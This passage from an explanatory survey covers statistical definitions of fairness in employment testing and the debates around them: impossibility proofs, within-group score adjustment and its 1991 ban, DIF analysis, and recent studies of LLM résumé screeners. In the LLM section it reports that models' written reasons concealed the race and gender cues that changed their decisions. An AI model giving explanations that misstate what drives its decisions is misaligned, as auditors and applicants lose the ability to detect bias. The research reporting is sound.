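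The remaining premise is that the records are accurate. COMPAS's developers and critics both relied on rearrest records, but Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, that group's recorded base rate is too high relative to the other's. Similarly, if supervisors recorded only two-thirds of group 2's real successes, a true base rate of 60% would appear as 40%. The equation would still hold for the recorded outcomes, but the gap in base rates that causes the conflict would come from the supervisors' recording. An employer in that position should correct the ratings before deciding which fairness criterion to give up.

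### Whether fairness requires every criterion

Failing to meet all the criteria is less worrying if some of them are not requirements of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) uses an imaginary case to make a broader argument.

Everyone in the case gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could predict better, and the predictor ignores which room anyone is in. Suppose the coins land in exactly the proportions on their labels:

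| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

The base rates are equal, but every rate below them differs because room B has more borderline coins, which are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that a predictor can violate all of these criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. Hedden examines eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups as requirements of fairness. If fairness requires only that one, the impossibility proofs do not create a moral dilemma.

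A critical reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the other criteria are not necessary for every automated system. But it argues that Hedden's case does not apply to most systems in use, and that the criteria might still be necessary for some common ones. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) concludes that calibration, too, may be a requirement in one setting and not in another, and warns against generalising from single examples.

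Hedden's case shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness. We can conclude much less from it about hiring, where no label gives an applicant's true chance of success and where race or sex may have affected the qualifications on the résumé. Hedden accepts these differences and allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. Hedden also assesses predictions, and leaves open that people may use a fair prediction unfairly.

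Calibration is not enough to make a procedure fair either, as Hedden agrees. Suppose a model ignored the qualifications of everyone in group 2 and scored them all 0.4, the group's base rate. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but an employer with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all 400 of the group's capable applicants.

Another response is to weaken calibration and keep the other criteria. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal true and false positive rates across groups even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

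### How test researchers responded

In the 1970s, test researchers turned from the mathematics of the definitions to the values behind them. In 1976 John Hunter and Frank Schmidt described three ethical positions. *Unqualified individualism* holds that an employer should choose the people with the highest predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including group membership. *Qualified individualism* also holds that the employer should choose them, but without using group membership. The *quota* position gives each group a set share of the places.

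In the earlier example with different intercepts, the three positions lead to different decisions, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Two applicants from different groups both score 60. Group 1's line predicts performance of 60 for its applicant and group 2's line predicts 54 for the other, while the common line predicts 57 for both. An unqualified individualist would prefer the applicant from group 1. A qualified individualist would treat the two as equal, and a supporter of quotas would first ask how many places each group had left.

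Lee Cronbach's essay of the same year, *Equity in Selection: Where Psychometrics and Political Philosophy Meet*, treated the choice of a definition as a political question that measurement alone could not settle. Petersen and Novick thought the existing definitions could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They proposed instead to maximise expected utility, the average value of the results.

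Their approach works as follows. Suppose an employer values a recruit who succeeds at +3 and one who fails at −4. It must also decide how much harm it does by rejecting a capable applicant from group 2. The table applies four possible answers to the four cutoffs from the earlier example, with the best total in bold:

| Cost of rejecting a capable applicant | Select 320 | Select 400 | Select 450 | Select 600 |
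|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **400** | 360 | 300 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | **120** | 100 | −50 |
| 4 | −240 | −120 | **−100** | −150 |
| 6 | −560 | −360 | −300 | **−250** |

For example, selecting 400 people gives 280 successes, 120 failures and 120 capable applicants rejected. If each success adds 3, each failure subtracts 4 and each capable applicant rejected subtracts 2, the total is (280 × 3) − (120 × 4) − (120 × 2) = 120.

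If group 1's cutoff stays the same, the four best choices satisfy, in order, Linn's condition, Thorndike's, Cole's and equal selection rates. An employer who prefers one of these definitions is therefore acting as if it gives a particular weight to the rejection of capable applicants.

If the employer values outcomes identically in both groups, the method gives Einhorn and Bass's rule, which sets the same minimum chance of success for everyone. At a cost of 2, that minimum is 4/9, or about 44%. Setting different minimums for the two groups would need a further reason, such as the social value of reducing disadvantage.

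In *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, Petersen (1976) worked out the method both with and without a limit on the number of people selected. Stating the values openly is an advantage, but someone still has to choose them, and adding them up requires further assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that adding them up usually means evaluating each decision separately and assuming that an error harms everyone equally. But rejection probably does more harm to an applicant whom every other employer has turned down than to one with three offers.

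The utility approach did not produce agreement either. In their 2001 retrospective, Cole and Zieky called the results of this research "ultimately disappointing". They added that nobody had found a statistic that clearly showed whether even a single question was fair, and that measurement specialists and the public often disagreed about what fairness meant.

### What an audit report should state

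Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same LLM screener and both be correct. In the worked example, the vendor's auditor could report that recruits from both groups succeed equally often, while an auditor for rejected applicants could report that the model turns away more of group 2's capable people. A claim that the model "passed a fairness test" is therefore uninformative unless the auditor names the criterion and explains why it suits the decision.

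The auditor should justify the choice of criterion by how the employer uses the model. If recruiters read the score and make their own decisions, calibration by group matters because they need a 7 to mean the same thing for every applicant. If the model rejects people automatically, the true positive rate matters more, since no one will later notice the capable applicants it rejected. The auditor should choose the criterion and the acceptable margin before seeing the results, and publish the base rates and the other rates so that readers can see what the auditor gave up by choosing that criterion.

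The proofs apply only when each person has an outcome that the model is trying to predict. An audit that compares an LLM's career advice to men and women usually has no such outcome. Suppose it finds that the advice is equally encouraging but suggests lower salaries to women. No theorem prevents a developer from equalising both encouragement and salaries. The measures may disagree because they capture different qualities, because the encouragement rating is too crude to detect a difference, or because the sample is small. The auditor should investigate these explanations before accepting that the disparity is an unavoidable trade-off.

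## Adjusting scores to change group outcomes

If a test doesn't meet an employer's chosen definition of fairness, the employer can adjust the scores or change how it selects people. In the 1980s, US public employment offices tried the most direct adjustment, ranking each job seeker only against people from the same racial or ethnic group.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

State employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. In 1981, the US Employment Service gave them a method called within-group scoring. An office combined an applicant's results on the cognitive, perceptual and coordination parts of the test into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or "other") and referred applicants in order of percentile.

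Suppose scores in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the averages are 100 in group 1 and 90 in group 2. A score of 95 is at the 31st percentile in group 1 and the 69th in group 2. An applicant from group 1 would need 105 to reach the 69th percentile. Converting scores to percentiles within each group therefore has the same effect as adding 10 points to every score in group 2.

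The National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor, reviews the practice of adjusting scores to change group outcomes. Its chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* reports that in one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 both received a percentile score of 70.

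Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. Applicants did not know about the adjustment. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the practice, describes a Virginia applicant whose handout said that the percentiles compared him with people nationwide. The committee was much more sympathetic to score adjustment, but it also called this way of reporting scores deceptive.

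### The argument from unequal errors

The committee estimated that the test's correlation with job performance averaged 0.30 and fell between 0.20 and 0.40 for about 90% of jobs. At 0.30, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38% chance of performing better than the average worker, compared with 62% for someone at the 84th percentile. An employer who hires the highest scorers first will therefore turn away many capable people, and more of them will come from the group with lower average scores.

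A study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters illustrates the problem. The committee divided them into good and poor workers by their supervisors' ratings, and into those who passed and failed the test at an arbitrary cutoff:

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
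| Good workers among those who passed | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

Cole's true positive rate, in the first row, suggests that the test is unfair to Black carpenters, but Linn's positive predictive value, in the last row, suggests that it favours them. The sample is small and the ratings may be biased, but the committee's larger analyses showed the same pattern.

The committee gave priority to the first row. It accepted that the errors depend on low scores and not on race, so a capable white applicant with a low score faces the same risk of rejection. It supported adjusting scores by group because it thought a test's weaknesses should not fall most heavily on people already disadvantaged by discrimination. This is a value judgement, which a critic can reject while accepting all of the committee's statistics.

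The committee also calculated what an adjustment would cost. It assumed that the majority group scored 0.9 standard deviations higher and that offices referred 20% of majority applicants. The last two columns assume that the test slightly overpredicts minority workers' performance:

| Referral rule | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance | Minority applicants referred, with overprediction | Correlation, with overprediction |
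|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4% | 0.22 | 3% | 0.23 |
| Within-group percentiles | 20% | 0.20 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Performance-based adjustment | 19% | 0.20 | 16% | 0.19 |

The performance-based adjustment is meant to give equally good workers the same distribution of scores in each group. If the gap in average scores is *m* and the correlation within each group is *r*, the test predicts a performance gap of *rm*, which accounts for *r* × *rm* = *r*²*m* of the gap in scores. The rule adds the remaining (1 − *r*²)*m* to each minority score. It adds 91% of the gap when the correlation is 0.3, which is almost the same as within-group scoring, but would add only 19% if the correlation were 0.9.

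The committee recommended that offices keep adjusting scores but tell employers more. It also suggested that offices refer everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking. In its example, an employer wants to see four of ten applicants. The top four by raw score are three white applicants and one Black applicant, and the top four by adjusted score are one white applicant and three Black applicants. Under the combined rule, the office refers all six people who appear on either list.

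### The objections and the 1991 ban

William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered within-group scoring intentional racial discrimination. An applicant could lose a referral to someone with a lower raw score solely because the two were of different races.

The adjusted scores were also misleading as predictions. If two groups differ by one standard deviation on a test that correlates 0.3 with performance, people from different groups with the same within-group percentile differ by 0.3 standard deviations in predicted performance. Adjusting the scores therefore introduces predictive bias into a test that had none. The committee acknowledged that the loss of accuracy is trivial when an employer hires one applicant in three but matters more when there are 10 or 20 good candidates for each job.

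The size of the adjustment was also questionable, because it was based on people already working in many different jobs, not on applicants for the job being filled. When the committee applied the rule to workers in 72 jobs and set the cutoff so that half of the nonminority workers would pass, the median pass rate for minority workers was 55%.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, with support from both parties. Under Section 106, those who select or refer applicants may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, set separate cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban did not make the committee's analysis of errors wrong, but employers who accepted that analysis had to look for other remedies.

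### Bands, extra predictors and Pareto-optimal weights

One alternative is *banding*, which treats scores as tied if measurement error could explain the difference between them. If a test has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the difference between two people's scores has a standard error of 10 × √(2 × 0.1) = 4.5. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a band of 8.8 points. If the top applicant scores 95, the employer treats everyone with at least 87 as equal and chooses among them on other grounds, such as experience. The cutoff is awkward because 87 counts as equal to 95 but 86 does not. Banding may also do little for group balance unless the other grounds favour the lower-scoring group, and using race as one of them raises the legal problem again.

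Employers can also add a predictor on which the groups differ less. Suppose a test correlates 0.30 with performance and has a group gap of 1.0 standard deviation, while a structured interview correlates 0.25 and has a gap of 0.2. If the two are uncorrelated within each group, the employer can find the correlation and the gap for any mixture by taking the weighted sum and dividing by √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights:

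| Weights (test : interview) | Correlation with performance | Group gap | Impact ratio if 20% of group 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Interview only | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Equal weights reduce the gap to 0.85 rather than the simple average of 0.6, because the combined score's spread is smaller than the sum of its parts' spreads. A weighting is *Pareto-optimal* if no other weighting improves one goal without harming the other. Using the test alone is not Pareto-optimal, because the 1 : 3 mixture predicts better and has half the gap. The other four rows are Pareto-optimal, so choosing among them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for balance. None of the four reaches a ratio of 0.8.

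Machine-learning versions do this during training by adding a penalty for group differences to the model's prediction error. A larger penalty leads to smaller differences. In both versions, the weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample, so some of the improvement disappears with new applicants. If a developer tunes a model until two groups of 50 have the same average score, the true gap could still be as large as 0.4 standard deviations. With a cutoff that passes 58% of group 1, the impact ratio would then be 0.73. With 1,000 people in each group, the worst-case impact ratio would be about 0.94.

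Balancing models before use did not prevent adverse impact in the pymetrics records. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 sales positions.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

Someone who uses an LLM through a vendor's service cannot change its weights, but can write instructions. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias when the prompt contained little besides a résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held for prompts more like an employer's. They used real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.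 Some prompts also described the company with text from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

With the simple prompts, the race gap in four open models was no more than about two percentage points. When Karvonen and Marks added a description of Meta to the prompt, Mistral Small 24B, one of the four, recommended interviews for Black candidates 11 points more often than for White candidates with the same résumés. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasons before the answer removed the gap in these three commercial models, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

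All the substantial gaps favoured Black and female candidates, although *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the direction has varied between model generations. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cues changed, but its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

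These prompts were still simpler than real ones, as they mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. But Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, got a similar result with 60 Japanese-format résumés and five models. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore gender, tested in only one wording, did not significantly change the gap.

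Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that neither including a diversity statement nor asking for reasons reliably reduced gender gaps in models from 2023 and 2024. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

### Removing names

In the Japanese experiment, removing names eliminated nearly all of the gender gap. This was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the name. The result confirms that the names caused the gap, but it doesn't show how well the method works on résumés that contain other clues to gender. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of requests.

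*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) examined clues other than names. The researchers made 4,100 versions of 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, mainly using languages for ethnicity and leisure activities for gender. In the hiring tests, 18 models tended to rank résumés with Chinese or Caucasian male markers above those with Malay or Indian female markers. The researchers chose strongly stereotyped markers, so the experiment shows that a model can react to such clues, but not how often it would with real applicants.

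Ordinary wording can also contribute to group differences. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The male versions received estimates 1% to 3% higher on average. A smaller test measured the cues separately. Names, titles and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable. The rest came from descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which deleting the name does not remove.

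### Editing and retraining the model

Karvonen and Marks also changed the open models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. At each layer, they averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about White people, and defined a race direction from the difference between the two averages. They defined a gender direction the same way. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along each direction. For example, if the group averages were 3 and 1 along the race direction, every activation would move to 2 along that direction.

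This edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than one point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, the acceptance rate fell from 40% to 33% for Mistral Small 24B and rose from 54% to 67% for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot fully explain Gemma's 13.5-point rise. Even with race and gender gaps of 11 points each, moving every group to a rate between the old ones could change the average by at most 11 points, so the edit must have affected other parts of the model's judgement. The experiment did not measure candidate quality, so nobody can tell whether the additional acceptances were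 good decisions.

Developers can also change a model through further training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examines alignment, the training that adapts a model to human preferences. Models chose between two candidates whose résumés stated their race, gender and disability status. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than those without disabilities.

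In ten comparisons of the same model before and after alignment, the advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, and the penalty for disability became 2.5 times as large. The weight on qualifications also became 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, because the unaligned models had chosen almost at random. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the weight on race and gender rose by roughly 10% to 50%, while the weight on disability fell. Much of the increase in group differences therefore reflects more consistent choices overall.

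### Removed error or undisclosed adjustment

Take the earlier example of a model whose lower ratings for group 2 imply a performance gap of 0.15 standard deviations, and suppose the developer retrains it until the average ratings are equal. If the groups perform equally well, the training removed an error. If group 2 really does perform 0.15 lower on average, the new scores overpredict its performance, just as within-group percentiles did. The selection rates are the same either way, so an auditor needs other evidence:

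| Evidence | Suggests a removed error | Suggests an adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance at equal scores | Group 2 did better than its scores predicted before training, and as predicted afterwards | Group 2 did as predicted before training, and worse afterwards |
| Changing only the name | No effect after training | The name alone raises the score after training |
| Ranking within group 2 | Predicts performance better after training | Unchanged |

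Performance data are the strongest evidence if the performance ratings are fair. The ranking test can miss a real correction, because if a model underrated everyone in group 2 by the same amount, fixing the error would not change their order. An effect of the name on the model's scores shows that the model is using group membership, but not why. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences about groups are accurate. For instance, a model might treat the same qualifications as a sign of greater ability in someone who faced more obstacles to getting them.

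By the name test, the models that Karvonen and Marks gave realistic prompts were applying something like a score adjustment, whether or not anyone intended it. This adjustment was harder to disclose than the Employment Service's, because officials had conversion tables they could have published, while the size of a model's preference changed with the company description in the prompt.

The law on such adjustments is unsettled. It is unclear whether an LLM's opinion of a résumé is an "employment-related test" under the 1991 Act. It is also unclear whether training that uses race to balance a model alters results "on the basis of" race if the finished model never receives a race label. Internal edits are particularly hard to classify because they apply one formula to everyone, but the formula moves Black and White applicants in opposite directions.

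In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because of how the results differed by race. The Court said employers may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Developers could argue that balancing a model's outcomes across groups before it is used counts as design, and opponents could reply that this changes people's scores based on race.

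### Auditing the mitigated system

An auditor should test the system with its mitigation on, using the employer's actual prompt, company description, answer format and cutoff. The résumés should keep the languages, activities and wording that remain after the system removes names. The auditor should then run the same applications without the mitigation and compare acceptance rates, refusals and group gaps between the two runs.

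An auditor without performance data can check accuracy using pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better qualified, as Castleman and colleagues did. They also propose measuring how often a model fails to prefer the better candidate, separately for each combination of groups. Suppose this error rate is 5% before the mitigation, whichever group the better candidate is from. If the mitigation changes it to 2% when the better candidate is from group 2 and 12% when the better candidate is from group 1, the model may look more balanced overall while making more mistakes.

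## Measurement bias: whether a question or rating means the same in each group

Whether adjusting a score corrects an error or introduces one depends on how accurate the score was for each group to begin with. A score has *measurement bias* if people with the same level of the quality it measures get systematically different scores because of their group. If it has none, psychologists say that it has *measurement invariance*. Writing *T* for a person's true level, this means that

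P(*R* | *T*, *A*) = P(*R* | *T*)

A test has no measurement bias if, once we know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score any better. The groups can still have different average scores if they differ in ability.

Cleary's condition looks similar, but it concerns the performance of people with equal scores, while measurement invariance concerns the scores of people with equal ability. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) suggests that psychologists long used both as definitions of bias because they thought the two were the same property. The testing profession's main guide, the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, defines a fair test partly as one whose scores mean the same thing for all test-takers (Center for Assessment, *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, 2025).

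Nobody can observe *T*, so every method for finding measurement bias needs a substitute for it.

### Comparing people matched on ability

In 1979 Janice Scheuneman called a test question unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. The score on the whole test is usually used as a substitute for ability. A question that fails this condition has *differential item functioning* (DIF). Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from *impact*, the raw difference in performance between groups, which may reflect a real difference in ability.

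Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, adapted a method from medical statistics to detect DIF. The analyst sorts test-takers by total score and compares a *focal group*, the one the analyst is concerned about, with a *reference group* at each level. In this invented example there are two levels, with 100 people from each group at each:

| Total score | Group | Right | Wrong | Odds of a right answer |
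|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reference | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Low | Focal | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| High | Reference | 80 | 20 | 4.00 |
| High | Focal | 70 | 30 | 2.33 |

The reference group's odds are 1.56 times the focal group's among low scorers and 1.71 times among high scorers. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into a common odds ratio. At each level, the analyst multiplies the reference group's right answers by the focal group's wrong answers, and divides by the number of people at that level. The sum of these results goes on top. The sum of the opposite products (reference wrong times focal right) goes underneath:

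(40 × 70/200 + 80 × 30/200) / (60 × 30/200 + 20 × 70/200) = 26/16 = 1.625

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) takes the ratio's natural logarithm and multiplies it by −2.35 to put it on ETS's own scale of question difficulty. Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a software guide, uses the same conversion. Here the result is −1.14, and the minus sign means the question is harder for the focal group.

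*A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the categories ETS uses. A question falls in category A if its value is between −1.0 and 1.0 or does not differ significantly from zero. It falls in category C if its value is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly greater than 1.0 in size. All other questions fall in category B. With 400 people, the example's −1.14 differs significantly from zero (the chi-square statistic is 4.3, and 3.84 is enough), so the question falls in category B. With half as many people and the same percentages, the statistic would be 1.9 and the question would fall in category A, so a small sample can make a question look harmless.

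ETS test developers prefer category A questions and may use one from category C only if the test needs it and they document why its DIF is not unfair. They have to judge this because DIF does not prove bias. In Zieky's example, a question about breast cancer may be easier for women than for men with the same total score. The question is fair in a nursing exam, because every nurse should know the answer, but might be unfair in a general knowledge test. A geometry question can also show DIF on a test that is mostly algebra, because matching people on their total score matches them mainly on algebra.

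The common odds ratio can also miss DIF that changes direction. If the two groups swapped results among the high scorers, so that the focal group got 80 right and the reference group 70, the ratio would be exactly 1, even though the question would be harder for the focal group's low scorers and easier for its high scorers.

*Item response theory* can reveal this pattern because it describes each question by a curve showing how the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A question has DIF if the groups need different curves, and in this case the curves cross. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, questions differ only in difficulty. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) explains that under this model, a question with the same curve for each group will also show no DIF in a suitably matched Mantel-Haenszel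 test. The two methods can disagree under more complicated models.

*Multi-group factor analysis* does a similar job for ratings and subtest scores. It models each score as a starting value, plus ability multiplied by a *loading*, plus error:

*R* = *c* + *lT* + error

The analyst then checks whether the groups have the same loadings *l*, starting values *c* and amount of error. If the loadings match but one group's starting value is two points lower, everyone in that group scores two points too low. Comparing group averages therefore requires both the loadings and the starting values to match.

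### When the total score is biased too

The total score includes the questions suspected of bias. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and people of a certain ability in the reference group answer 75% of them correctly. Equally able people in the focal group also answer 75% of the 80 fair questions correctly, but only 55% of the 20 biased ones, so they score 71 instead of 75.

An analyst who matches people on a total score of 75 will compare these reference-group members with more able focal-group members, who answer 79% of the fair questions and 59% of the biased ones correctly. The gap on the biased questions will then appear to be 16 points instead of 20, and the fair questions will appear to favour the focal group by 4 points. If all 100 questions had the same 20-point bias, the analyst would find no gap on any of them.

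Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, concluded that these methods can show only whether a question is more or less biased than the rest of the test. They added that the ordinary practice of favouring questions that correlate strongly with the total score can make the bias worse. If a fifth of the questions favour one group, those questions can have the strongest correlations, so test developers will keep them and write more like them.

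ETS partly addresses the problem by running the analysis twice. After the first run, it removes the questions with high DIF from the total and matches people on the remaining questions. In the example with 20 biased questions, this would restore the full 20-point gap if the first run identified all of them. It would not help if every question were equally biased. Zieky's answer in that case is to collect other evidence that the total score is valid.

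### The Golden Rule settlement

Shapiro and colleagues had worked for the plaintiff in a lawsuit that took a different approach. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black applicants sued ETS and the Illinois insurance director over the state's licensing exam for insurance agents. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported the settlement terms. ETS would give priority to questions that at least 40% of test-takers answered correctly, both overall and within the Black and white groups, and on which the two groups' correct-answer rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. It could use other questions if it ran short of these. ETS paid no damages and admitted no fault.

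This rule uses impact rather than DIF, so it can favor a question with DIF over one without it. The question in the Mantel-Haenszel example has DIF, but the settlement would give it priority because 60% of the reference group and 50% of the focal group answer it correctly. Now suppose that 75% of the reference group and 25% of the focal group are high scorers, and that 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers in both groups answer a question correctly. This question has no DIF, but the settlement would give it low priority because the groups' overall rates are 70% and 50%.

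Under the Golden Rule procedure, test developers would favor a question that 65% of high scorers and 55% of low scorers get right, because the rates of correct answers in the groups being compared differ by only 5 points. That question barely distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones, so a test made of such questions would have smaller group gaps partly because it measured less. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the procedure to SAT questions and found that it did not detect biased questions effectively and might make tests less reliable and valid.

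ETS's lawyer objected at the time that inferring bias from different pass rates was "an unwarranted inferential leap". Martin Shapiro, who helped design the settlement, replied that when two questions cover the same content and are equally difficult, there is no good reason to use the one with the larger racial gap. This is a reasonable argument for reducing adverse impact if the two questions also measure the content equally well, but the settlement did not require that they do. The argument also does not make the raw gap a measure of bias. Shapiro and colleagues were right that DIF is circular, but the raw gap avoids this problem only because it does not account for ability at all.

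### How an unbiased test can show predictive bias

A test with no measurement bias will usually fail Cleary's condition if the groups differ in ability. Roger Millsap proved several versions of this result, including the one about intercepts in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998). The simplest case can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that a test score is true ability plus random error, and that the error is of the same size in both groups. Performance is *Y* = *a* + *bT* plus other influences that do not depend on the group. Let *r* be the test's reliability, here the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from real differences in ability. People who score above their group's average have, on the whole, been a little lucky, so the best estimate of their ability lies between their score and that average:

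expected *T* = *rR* + (1 − *r*) × the group's average ability

Putting this into the equation for performance gives:

expected *Y* = *a* + *brR* + *b*(1 − *r*) × the group's average ability

Both groups' regression lines have the slope *br*, but their intercepts differ by

*b*(1 − *r*) × the gap in average ability

For example, let group 1 average 60 and group 2 average 50, with *r* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5. Someone who scores 60 has an expected ability of 60 in group 1 but 58 in group 2, so their expected performance differs by 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 point. A common line overpredicts group 2's performance even though the test is equally accurate for everyone. To remove this overprediction, the tester would have to bias the test by scoring everyone in group 2 too low by 2.5 points.

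The two conditions can both hold if the test is perfectly reliable, the groups have the same average ability, or ability does not affect performance. They can also both hold if another influence on performance happens to offset the gap.

The apparent bias can reverse when we compare the test scores of people who perform equally well, instead of the performance of people with equal scores. Suppose ability explains a quarter of the variation in performance within each group. Group 2's members then score 7.5 points lower on average than group 1's members who perform equally well. A critic could cite this gap as bias against group 2, while a defender of the test could cite the overprediction as bias in group 2's favour. Neither finding would show that the test measures anyone wrongly.

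The size and direction of an intercept gap provide some evidence about its cause. If a test correlates 0.3 with performance and has a reliability of 0.8, and the groups' scores differ by one standard deviation, measurement error alone would produce overprediction of 0.075 standard deviations. A much larger gap needs another explanation, such as biased performance ratings. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis that Millsap supervised, explains that if the slopes are equal and both measures are unbiased indicators of one ability, the group with more of that ability must have the higher intercept. The reverse pattern means at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The thesis also found that, with a single predictor, the standard test of the model's fit often fails to detect a violation.

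Both problems occur in real data. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) examined measurement and prediction together at 176 US colleges. Nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences were no longer significant after a correction for measurement error, though such corrections also make estimates less precise. On the SAT mathematics section, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same underlying ability. The study estimated that ability from SAT sections and high school grades. This method has to assume that at least one of these measures is unbiased, which is a version of the circularity in DIF analysis.

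Borsboom and colleagues argue that if psychologists must choose one definition of bias, it should be measurement bias. Otherwise they would have to call a test unbiased even when equally able people get different scores because of their race. They also point out that predictive bias depends on which outcome the researcher picks and when they measure it. These are good reasons if the goal is to know whether a score describes people accurately. An employer trying to forecast performance still needs the regression, and can at least check performance against records, which isn't possible for true ability.

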